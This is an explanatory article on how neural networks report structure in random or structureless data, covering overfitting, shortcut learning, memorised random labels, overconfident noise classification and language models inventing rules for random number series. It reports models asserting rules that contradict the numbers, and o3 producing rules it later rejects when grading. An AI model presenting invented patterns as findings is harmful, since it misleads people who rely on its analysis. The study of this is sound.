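# False patterns: how neural networks report structure in random or structureless data

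## What counts as a false pattern

Neural networks are programs that learn regularities from examples, and they sometimes report ones that are absent from the thing under study. A network may report a rule behind random numbers, words in a silent recording, a diagnosis from a scan that nobody attached, or an effect in a table whose entries someone has scrambled. Because the output usually looks like a correct one, researchers test for the error with data whose right answer they already know.

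Suppose someone puts slips numbered 1 to 10 in a bag, then draws one and puts it back five times, getting 3, 8, 2, 9, 4. No rule generated these numbers, but it is easy to find one that fits them. The differences between neighbours are 5, −6, 7, −5. Taking differences repeatedly gives −11, 13, −12, then 24, −25, and finally −49. If the last difference is assumed to stay constant, this gives a polynomial of degree four that reproduces all five draws exactly. It also predicts that the sixth draw will be −87, which is not on any of the slips.

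Language models given random series often assert a rule too, as *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) documents.

### Training, prediction and prompts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In training, the network processes a great many examples. For each one, a formula called the training objective scores the output, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Engineers normally hold back some examples as a test set, to see how the network does on cases it was not trained on. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well, but the network's design favours some of them over others. This tendency is called the network's inductive bias.

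A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It outputs a probability for every possible token, a program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers or on ratings of answers. The prompt is the text the model continues, including any question and data. The model's learned prior is what training has made probable before the model processes a particular input. An abstention, such as "There is no pattern here", is one of many possible continuations, and its probability depends on the training and the wording of the prompt.

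### Three errors and the test for each

If a network answers the question about the five draws with the polynomial, it has found a chance pattern, which is a regularity present in the sample but not in the process that produced it. The polynomial fits all five numbers, so it takes a sixth draw to show that the pattern doesn't hold. In machine learning, this is called overfitting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an overfitting rule as one that gives correct outputs on the training images but fails on new images from the same source.

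Suppose the network answers instead that the numbers alternate between odd and even. This is an invented pattern, and checking it against the input is enough to refute it, because the even numbers 8 and 2 are next to each other. For a table with a million rows, the check would require a calculation but no new data.

A related term in work on language models is intrinsic hallucination, which *HalluLens* (2025) defines as output that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. Such output can still be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but contradicts the text, which is what it should be checked against. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hallucination, which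 concerns whether individual statements are true, from illusory pattern perception, which concerns a relation that the model infers between statements that may all be accurate. The paper defines the size of illusory pattern perception as the strength of the relation as the model perceives it, minus the strength that the evidence supports. Such a relation is also an invented pattern, since checking it against the input exposes it.

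The shortcut is harder to catch. An engineer might train a network to sort number series into random and rule-made ones, using random series that all came from a program that prints decimal points (3.0, 8.0, 2.0). If the rule-made series have no decimal points, the network can get a perfect score by checking for them. This regularity is real in the collected data, but it comes from the program's formatting and has nothing to do with whether the numbers follow a rule. Testing the network on series collected elsewhere will reveal the problem, but testing it on more series from the same program will not.

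Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the objects appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures indicated that the experimenters meant shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The error therefore came from both the network's inductive bias and the data.

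Classifiers can also learn false patterns from photographs without anyone planting them. Most pictures of cows show grass, so classifiers that recognise cows on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A classifier may also label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Similarly, a classifier trained on X-rays can rely on markers that identify the hospital rather than on signs of disease.

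*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the predictor is in use. On this definition, the regularity is true of the training data. Grass does go with cows in the training data, and the mistake is to conclude that the network has learned to recognise cows.

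Telling a chance pattern from a shortcut requires testing first on new data from the original source. A chance pattern fails this test, while a shortcut passes it and fails only on data from elsewhere. Testing only on data from elsewhere doesn't distinguish the two, because a chance pattern usually fails there too.

### Two meanings of "random"

In the story of the five draws, nobody doubts that the numbers are random, because we are told they were drawn from a bag. Somebody who sees only the numbers would find it much harder to tell whether they are random.

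The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes the randomness of a process from the randomness of its product. A process is random if it runs on chance, whatever it produces. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have a 1 in 2^20 chance, about one in a million, of alternating strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads, and any particular messy-looking sequence is equally likely. A random process can therefore give an orderly product. A non-random process can also give a product that looks random. One example is the sequence made by writing the binary numbers in order without gaps (0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as every other block of the same length, as with coin tosses, but a one-line rule determines every digit.

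In the 1960s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently gave an exact definition of randomness for the output of a process. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. A string is random in this sense if its complexity is about equal to its length, which means it can't be compressed. "Print 01 a million times" is a short program for a string of two million digits, but the shortest program for a typical record of two million coin tosses must contain practically the whole record.

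Counting programs proves that most strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

This explains what was wrong with the polynomial. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, which take about as much room to write down as the five draws, so it compresses nothing. It was also bound to fit, because five coefficients can be chosen to match any five numbers. Whatever the sixth number is, a polynomial of degree five or lower will fit all six. Inspecting a short string therefore cannot prove that no rule produced it. Kolmogorov complexity is little help at this size, because changing the programming language can shift its value by up to a fixed number of bits, which can exceed the length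 of a string of five small numbers.

A long string may be random even though this cannot be proved. For any sound mathematical theory that contains enough arithmetic, there is a constant C such that the theory cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds C, although infinitely many strings do exceed it. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) states that such a theory can therefore prove randomness for only finitely many strings.

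A program could search through the theory's proofs one by one until it found one showing that some string has complexity above n, then print that string. The program consists of a fixed text plus the digits of n, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. If it printed a string, that string would have complexity below n, contradicting the proof. Since the theory is sound, no such proof exists for large n.

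In practice, an analyst can report that they failed to refute "no pattern", but can very rarely prove it from the data. Scoring a network's answer therefore requires knowing how the data were made. Data are structureless when the way they were made guarantees that the relation in question is absent.

### How chance produces patterns

A sample can show a pattern by chance even when the process that produced it contains no relation. Statisticians measure how surprising a result is with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By a common convention, a result counts as significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A single test on structureless data then has a 5% probability of giving a false positive, a reported effect where none exists.

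Twenty independent tests all come out clean with probability 0.95^20, which is about 0.36. The probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If you run 100 independent tests at the 5% level on data with no real patterns, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%. The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of columns in a table. Twenty unrelated columns form 190 pairs, and on average about 9.5 of them will look related at the 5% level.

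A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.0025, the overall probability of a false positive falls to just under 5%. But the correction requires the true number of tests, so readers can't apply it when someone tries 20 analyses and reports only the one that gave the wanted p-value, a practice known as p-hacking.

People are poor judges of whether data is random. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia in 1958, in a study of early schizophrenia, for seeing connections without reason. It now covers the ordinary tendency to find meaning in unrelated things. The clustering illusion is the narrower habit of mistaking streaks and clumps in small random samples for more than chance. In twenty tosses of a fair coin, a run of four or more identical results occurs 77% of the time, more often than most people would guess.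 Points thrown at random into a square leave gaps and form clumps, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns against expecting them to spread evenly. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about where the German flying bombs were falling, and in 1946 R. D. Clarke showed that the hits closely fitted a random distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also make the opposite mistake and miss patterns in data that are not random.

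### Shuffled data

Random numbers are easy to make, but they do not look much like a medical table or a survey. Shuffling gives structureless data that do. Take a real table of patients, with measurements in some columns and a diagnosis in the last, and put the diagnoses in random order. Every column keeps exactly the values it had, with the same average and the same spread. Only the link between the diagnosis and the rest is gone. (The measurements are still related to one another, so the table is structureless only for questions about the diagnosis.)

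Statisticians shuffle labels to test whether a classifier has found anything. The procedure in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) is to shuffle the labels many times, compute the classifier's error for each relabelled set, and compare the error on the real labels with those errors. Suppose the classifier has a 30% error rate on the real labels and does that well or better in 12 of 999 shuffles. Counting the real labelling as one of 1,000 arrangements, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe this as a test of whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data.

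Researchers can also test a network by giving it a shuffled table and asking what predicts the diagnosis. Any relation it reports is a false positive. Some false positives are expected, because shuffled tables contain chance patterns like any other random sample. A careful analyst who runs one planned test per table at the 5% level will still report an effect in about one table out of twenty, so only a rate above that counts against the network.

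A classifier that relies on a shortcut easily passes the shuffling test, which detects any connection between the labels and the inputs. In the cow pictures, the label is connected to both the grass and the cow, and shuffling breaks both links. The classifier therefore does better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, whether it relied on the grass or the cow.

The way labels are shuffled also affects how often a test reports a false pattern. *Terrain-Surface-Area Cover from LiDAR* (2026) gives an example from laser scanning, where each label records whether a pulse of light produced a return and the test checks whether the average rate of returns is the same everywhere. Shuffling the labels across positions makes every pulse independent of its neighbours. Real returns can be clustered even when the average rate is constant, and clustered data produce extreme test values more often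 than the shuffled copies do. The test then reports an effect too often, because its null hypothesis rules out clustering as well as differences in the average rate. Moving the labels in whole blocks, or shifting them all together, preserves the clustering and restores the intended false-positive rate.

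## Image classifiers trained on random labels

An image classifier is a network that takes a picture's pixels as input and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ship". If its training pictures have random labels, any rule that fits those labels is a chance pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels with random ones, and standard classifiers reproduced them almost perfectly.

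### The experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues gave each training picture a random class and kept it fixed, so every pass over the data used the same pairs of pictures and classes. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks in the table had no regularisation, a general term for techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training data.

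| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1.7 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 1.2 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

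The networks trained on random labels did no better on new pictures than guessing, which scores 10% with ten classes. With true labels, all four designs reached 100% on the training pictures, so training accuracy hardly distinguishes real labels from random ones. If an analyst ran the permutation test that Ojala and Garriga describe on training errors, the Inception network would make no errors with the real labels and presumably none with any shuffle, so the p-value would be 1. The test is informative only with errors on held-out pictures.

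The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on the randomly labeled training images and 0.11% on test images, about the same as the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized the images, either by shuffling the pixels of each image in a different order or by replacing them with random values of the same mean and variance. The networks still fitted the labels, and started to do so sooner than with intact photographs and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

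In further runs, only some of the labels were random. The networks fitted all of the training labels however many were random, but the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. So a network can learn the pattern that remains in the data while also memorising the random labels.

Regularisation did not stop the networks from memorising random labels. Two common techniques are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. With both turned on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The small AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels with weight decay. Removing all regularisation from the ImageNet network trained on true labels lowered its test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still about 600 times the accuracy expected from guessing.

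### Why a network can fit noise

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds the results and assigns one of two classes according to the sign of the sum. Geometrically, it divides the space with a flat surface through the origin. N points have 2^N possible labelings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number that a linear classifier can separate:

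C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1.

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. For four points in the plane, N = 4 and d = 2, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings. You can check this by rotating a line through the origin a full turn, with one side of it labeled positive. The line passes over each of the four points twice, and the labeling changes each time, giving eight in total.

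Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. A separable labeling of the old points yields two labelings of the larger set if a separating surface can pass through the new point, because a slight shift of the surface puts that point on either side. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the surface to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labelings yield two, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). For the example, this is 6 + 2 = 8.

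A linear classifier with five weights can separate 10,072 of the 1,048,576 possible labelings of twenty points, or about 1%. With ten weights it can separate exactly half of them, and with twenty weights it can separate them all. Cover therefore puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight.

Deep networks aren't linear, so this count doesn't apply to them directly. But Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points. The network first projects every input onto a line, which takes d weights and turns the inputs into n different numbers. Each of n units has a threshold just below one of these numbers and outputs zero for anything under it. From the lowest number to the highest, each point activates exactly one unit that was off for all earlier points, so that unit's output weight can be set to give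 the point its label without changing the earlier results. Each CIFAR-10 picture had 2,352 input numbers after cropping, so 102,352 weights would be enough for all 50,000 pictures. The smallest network in the table has about twelve times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the experiment was needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

Cover's count also shows that fitting random labels can leave a new point's label undetermined. By Orhan's argument, with N points and d weights, a new point could fall on either side of the boundary for C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) separable labelings. For twenty points and ten weights, this is about 65% of them.

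Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, their confidence and their disagreement with one another both grew during training, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less. Comparing several networks' predictions on new images can therefore reveal memorization without the correct labels, although networks that all rely on the same shortcut would presumably agree too.

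Attri and Guth found that the number of passes their networks needed to fit 95% of the labels followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training pictures. With random labels and a fixed batch size, the formula gives about 59 passes for 3,125 pictures and 36 for 50,000, so the networks were not simply storing each picture-label pair separately. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) had found that fully connected networks of a fixed size, trained on handwritten digits, needed more passes when there was more noise data. The mechanism behind Attri and Guth's result is unknown.

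### Measuring the capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much random data a language model can memorise. They trained small models from scratch on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model gives a string the probability p, a compression program using the model needs about −log₂ p bits to store it. The amount the model has memorised is 704 bits minus that number.

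The total saving grew with the number of strings and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 complete strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The number of bits stored per weight depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same approach to random labels with a different family of models and reports 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished language model, and reports 2.00 bits per adapter weight for one model. All of these figures are best read as lower bounds, because longer or better training might store more.

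The adapter experiments also show how poorly a learned prior can fit random data. Before the extra training, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random string that takes 704 bits when all tokens are treated as equally likely. Training on random strings reduced this to about 840 bits, even for strings outside the training set, because the adapter had learned that the tokens were roughly equally likely.

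### Why the same networks work on real photographs

The Inception network could also have memorised all the true labels, yet when trained on them it classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly. One reason seems to be that networks learn the patterns many pictures share before they learn individual exceptions. When Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training pictures, accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

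They also measured how often a tiny change to a picture could change the predicted class. This became much more common as the network moved on to the random labels, which indicates a more complicated boundary between the classes. In another experiment, they trained networks for a single pass from 100 different starting points. With real data, the networks classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never. With noise images, the examples differed about as much as chance would produce, as expected if no shared patterns made some of them easy.

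Arpit and colleagues disagree somewhat with Zhang and colleagues about regularisation. They found that dropout, at suitable strengths, could greatly limit how well networks fit random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. Both results can hold, since a technique may slow memorising without being the reason networks generalise.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give another explanation in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They argue that real problems tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks favour outputs with short descriptions. This match matters because of a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible two-class problems. The labelings that agree with any given training set assign each unseen example to either class equally often, so a method can only beat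 guessing if its inductive bias suits the problems it meets.

Researchers compressed trained networks and used them to encode the labels of real datasets. The network and the corrections to its predictions together usually took far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels, which is practically impossible for random labels. The researchers also generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive binary sequences much more often than coin tosses would. So part of the preference for simple sequences comes from the design of the network, and training on text strengthens it.

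*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label experiment and examines the rank of the inner layers, which is the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can vary. It finds low rank in networks trained on true labels and much higher rank in those trained on random ones.

### Objections to simplicity as the explanation

The length of the shortest description depends on the language used, and no program can compute it in general. The GPT-3 result concerns formulas built from addition, multiplication and integer division. It doesn't show that one measure of simplicity also covers photographs.

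Computable measures have not always predicted which network does better. Zhang and colleagues examined one such measure, the overall size of the weights (the norm), in linear models that classify handwritten digits. Without preprocessing, the smallest-norm solution that fitted all the training data had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a standard transformation of the images, the norm rose to 390, but the error fell to 0.6%.

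A simple rule can also be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues' network learned to tell stars from moons by their location, a simple rule that was nonetheless a shortcut.

Morris and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on capacity. When they trained models on real text, performance on new text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded what the model could memorise. They mention a theory that a full model has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces general patterns. I would not extend this explanation to image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 networks could fit 50,000 arbitrary labels, so they had enough capacity to memorise the true ones, yet they still generalised.

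It is still unclear why networks that can fit noise find general solutions on real data. Arpit and colleagues left the question open, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation five years later. Recent work treats memorising and generalising as things a network does at the same time. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which some labels follow a rule and the rest are random, with a separate error for each kind. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attaches extra outputs to a network to measure how well its layers can predict random labels during normal training. Its experiments indicate that memorising can hinder generalisation but sometimes helps it.

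### Confident labels for noise images

A classifier trained on correctly labelled photographs can still report an object in an image of noise that contains none. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary search. A program started from random pixels, made random changes and kept each changed image that raised the network's score for some class. Within 50 generations, a network trained on handwritten digits classified images that looked like static as digits with more than 99.99% confidence.

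The search was less successful against a network trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence for static-like images was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that reached at least 99%. These are the worst cases that a search could find, and random static would rarely produce such high confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the average confidence of image classifiers on noise. The noise images were made by scrambling the pixels of photographs or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class an average probability of 82.5% on these images, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs. A classifier of handwritten digits averaged 46.3% on noise.

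They also proved that confidence must grow far from the training data in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the highest class score and the others grows linearly with α.

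The network uses the softmax formula to turn scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. With two classes whose scores differ by α/2, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. This increase comes from distance, without any further evidence for the class.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't explain the 82.5% by itself. A standard classifier also has no output for "none of these", so its probabilities must add up to 100% over the classes it has.

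Training can reduce a classifier's confidence on noise. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and rewarded equal probabilities for all classes, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The test error on photographs was 8.87% before and after, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the difference. A search near the noise images could still find images that the network classified with 98.5% confidence on average. Including such searches in the training reduced this to 11.2%, but multiplying the inputs by a large enough factor still produced high confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network that provably dominates the original classes far from the data.

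### When fitting noise becomes a false claim

A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels reproduces them correctly, but a person who takes its perfect training score as evidence that the pictures predict the labels is wrong. Scoring the network on 10,000 test pictures easily reveals the mistake. Guessing would score between about 9.4% and 10.6% in 95% of cases, and the Inception network scored 9.78%. A researcher who has only 60 patients and uses all of them for training cannot make this check, and the network may fit the patients' diagnoses perfectly even if the measurements are unrelated to the disease.

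## Language models asked to explain random numbers and compare equal groups

Unlike a standard image classifier, a language model can answer that the data contain no pattern. Two experiments measured how often models report a pattern when there is none. Researchers asked models to explain random numbers in one experiment and to choose between two groups with equally good records in the other.

### Explaining number series

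Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues describe the experiment with numbers in *The Idola Tribus of AI*. The title is Francis Bacon's name for the human habit of supposing more order in the world than there is. The researchers made 724 series of whole numbers:

- 262 followed a simple rule: a constant difference, a constant ratio, or differences that rose by a constant amount, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22.
- 262 were near-regular. They followed the same kinds of rule, but one term was too high or too low by 1.
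- 100 increased at random, each term being the previous one plus a random number from 1 to 10.
- 100 consisted of random numbers from 1 to 99.

The prompt showed the first five terms and asked the model to explain "the regularity" in one sentence, wording that implies there is one. The five models tested were GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3. o3, o4-mini and Gemini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

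This produced 3,620 explanations, which the researchers graded with o3. The model received each explanation along with the series and the method used to generate it. An explanation passed if it didn't contradict any of the five numbers. For the random and near-regular series, the answer "this is random" also passed.

All five models correctly explained every series with a constant difference. On the 100 unrestricted random series, the average success rate was 26.8%, made up of 12.8% of answers that described the series as random and 14.0% that gave a rule fitting all five numbers. The remaining 73.2% gave explanations that did not fit the numbers.

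Most of the answers were therefore invented patterns. For example, o3 explained the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 by saying that each term comes from reversing the digits of the previous one and alternately adding and subtracting 29. This works only for the first step, where 54 reversed is 45 and 45 + 29 = 74. The next step gives 47 − 29 = 18, but the third term is 24.

The rules that do fit are chance patterns. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 found that the terms in odd positions fall by 27 (86, 59, 32) and those in even positions (24, 48) rise by 24. Among random numbers from 1 to 99, the first, third and fifth terms are evenly spaced in about one series in 200, and any two even-position terms define a step. A model that can try hundreds of kinds of rule will sometimes find one like this. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, Gemini gave a more contrived rule that listed the first two terms as they were, described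 the rest as squares of odd numbers, and added 2 to the last because 7² is 49, not 51.

A rule that fits is a reasonable answer when a model is asked to find the regularity in five numbers, but it is still wrong about where the numbers came from. Counting both kinds, 87.2% of the answers to random series reported a pattern.

### Allowing "random" as an answer

Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the model that it could answer "random" if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer to the 100 random series.

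| Model | Original prompt: "random" | Original: fitting rule | Original: false rule | "Random" allowed: "random" | Allowed: fitting rule | Allowed: false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 92 | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| o3 | 28 | 24 | 48 | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 29 | 57 | 93 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 14 | 69 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 0 | 14 |
| Average | 12.8 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 2.2 | 22.0 |

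The average success rate rose from 26.8% to 78.0%, and o3's rose from 52% to 94%. Llama 3.3 gave a false rule for every random series until the prompt mentioned that it didn't have to give one. I doubt that most of the false rules came from an inability to tell random numbers from regular ones, because the models could give the right answer but usually didn't when the question assumed a pattern. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that models have an implicit compulsion to answer whatever they are asked, and training that rewards guessing is one possible source.

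Gemini was the exception, with a success rate of 31% before and 30% after. It answered "random" 30 times instead of 17, but it also stopped finding rules that fit, so its rate of false rules stayed at about 70%.

If the extra sentence simply suggested the word "random" to the models, they should also have used it for series with a real rule. They didn't do this for the fully regular series, where average success stayed the same or rose slightly for all three kinds of rule.

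On near-regular series, however, allowing the answer "random" led some models to miss real patterns. These series aren't random, because a rule determines all of their terms except for one small error. Average success on them rose from between 34% and 42% with the original prompt to between 45% and 54% when "random" was allowed, but those figures count "random" as a success. If we don't count it, the success rate for near-regular series with rising differences fell from 41.8% to 32.2%. For o4-mini it fell from 64% to 27%, because the model called 59% of these series random.

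On near-regular series, the models typically went wrong by ignoring the term that broke the pattern. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered that each term is eight more than the one before, although the last step is seven. That rule is wrong, but it's close to how the researchers made the series, so I think it's a milder error than the digit-reversing rule.

Prompts also affect abstention on other tasks. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions they can't answer, found that a carefully written system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) increased abstention. It also found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models are worse at abstaining than versions trained only to follow instructions.

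With number series, the reasoning models did better than the other two under the original prompt. This may be because a model can check a proposed rule by simple arithmetic while it reasons, but has no such check for a question with missing information.

### How much weight the number-series result can bear

Like the five draws from the bag, five terms are too few to determine a rule. A model could presumably have fit all 724 series by giving a degree-four polynomial each time. The researchers chose five terms as a compromise, since fewer would make rules easier to find and more would make the randomness more obvious. Having so few terms limits what can be concluded from the 14.0% of answers that fit, but the 73.2% that contradict the numbers in the prompt are wrong under any rule.

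The grader, o3, is another source of error. Before the main experiment, the researchers graded 21 explanations themselves, and o3 chose the same category for 17 of them. In three of the other four, o3 and the researchers disagreed only about which kind of correct explanation it was. In the fourth, o3 rejected a valid rule. One error in 21 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%, and the 21 explanations covered only four series. The percentages could therefore be off by quite a lot, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the drop from 73% to 22%.

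o3 also graded its own answers. Of its 100 answers to random series under the original prompt, it accepted 52, including the 28 that called the series random. That leaves 72 rules, of which it rejected 48, or two thirds. Ishikawa and colleagues take this to mean that o3 generated patterns even in cases where it recognised them as wrong. I'm not convinced, because the grading prompt also told o3 that the series was random, which it didn't know when it wrote the rules. Checking a finished rule is also easier than finding one. What the result does suggest is that a separate checking step would have caught many of the false rules.

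All five models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat on models from 2026. The closest follow-up, *HYDRA* (Ishikawa, Ohba and colleagues, 2026), is by some of the same researchers. It asked six models to propose hypotheses about realistic situations and suggest how to test them. Language models wrote the situations and graded the answers, and success rates ranged from 74.3% to 90.3%. The situations weren't random data, so these figures don't measure how often newer models would invent a rule.

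### Judging and predicting coin flips

Coin flips allow a more exact comparison with what a good reasoner should conclude. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a sequence of heads and tails came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. The sequences repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The model was highly confident that a sequence was random when it was short, but switched sharply to high confidence that it was non-random once it passed a certain length.

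Probability theory would lead us to expect a fairly quick switch. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of n flips with probability 2^−n. Under the non-random explanation, Bigelow and colleagues give the sequence a probability of 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of a rule are 2^(n−K). For a pattern that takes 10 bits to describe, the odds are 16 to 1 against a rule after 6 flips, equal after 10, and 16 to 1 in favour after 14.

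The same calculation shows why the rules proposed for random numbers deserve little belief. Five numbers from 1 to 99 take about 33 bits to write down, so a rule is worth proposing only if it is clearly shorter than that. Gemini's rule for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 uses about 13 bits to list the first two terms, and the formula and an exception add more.

GPT-3.5, which was older than any of the models in the number-series experiment, called short sequences random even when they repeated a pattern. This is probably partly because the prompt offered both answers. These results and the number-series results both suggest that the wording of the question strongly affects whether a model reports a pattern.

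Predicting the next flip doesn't require a verdict on randomness. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models up to 100 flips of a coin and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next one. The correct answer depends on what one believes about the coin beforehand. With a uniform prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely, it is

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips).

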